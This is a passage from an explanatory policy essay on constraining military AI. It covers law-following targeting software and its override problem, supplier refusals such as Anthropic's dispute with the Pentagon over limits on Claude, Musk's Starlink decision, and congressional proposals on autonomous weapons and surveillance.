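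A short list of plainly criminal acts would avoid many of these disputes. Congress could, for example, ban military software from firing on shipwrecked people, which the Pentagon's manual describes as clearly illegal. Software that followed this rule, and recognised the survivors in the water, would have blocked the second missile on 2 September 2025 but not the first, whose legality depends on whether the United States is really in an armed conflict with drug traffickers.

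False alarms are another problem. Suppose commanders give 10,000 orders, ten of which are plainly criminal, and the software rejects 90 percent of the criminal orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones. It would correctly reject nine orders and wrongly reject about 100. Commanders would quickly demand an override, with some reason, because a wrongly rejected order could leave soldiers undefended. But an officer planning a massacre could use the same override.

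The override could require a person outside the commander's unit to approve the strike. Law-following software would then be useful even if it were often wrong, because it would bring another person into the decision when an order looked criminal. Without a communications link, the drone would have to hold fire.

Software built to follow the law wouldn't do everything a human operator can. Stephen Lewis's crew had clearance to fire on a wounded man, and they could have declined even if a lawyer thought the strike was legal. Nothing in the software would make it reject a lawful order that many people would find cruel.

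### Suppliers that say no

A company that makes military software can also refuse, by limiting how customers may use it. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

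A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

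A supplier refuses a whole type of use, long before any strike. Anthropic couldn't have called off an attack on a particular truck, and its limits didn't cover other military work. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A person may have approved each attack, in which case none would have broken a rule against autonomous weapons.

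The Pentagon can also turn to another supplier. If five companies could supply the software and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. Open models, which anyone can download and run, make refusal harder still because their developers can't take them back. According to Gallego, the June memorandum directs the Pentagon to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies".

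The strongest objection is that nobody elected these companies. In 2023 Elon Musk said his company had declined an emergency request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He did not want SpaceX to take part in what he called a major act of war. But Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, and one businessman abroad prevented an attack its government had chosen.

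Any business, like any engineer, may decline work it thinks is wrong. If a contract's limits are public, a government knows in advance what it is buying and can choose another supplier if it disagrees. A hidden way to disable or redirect the software during a war is far more dangerous than public limits, because anyone who could use it to stop a massacre could also use it to help a coup. The appeals court was right that a supplier's influence over military software can be a security risk. That risk is a reason to restrict secret changes to the software, whatever uses the contract allows.

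Anthropic's refusal may have influenced Congress more than the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law links the Senate committee's proposals to the dispute, and both concern autonomous force and domestic surveillance. The proposals would ban using the technology to monitor or profile people in the United States but would still let the Pentagon build and use autonomous weapons.
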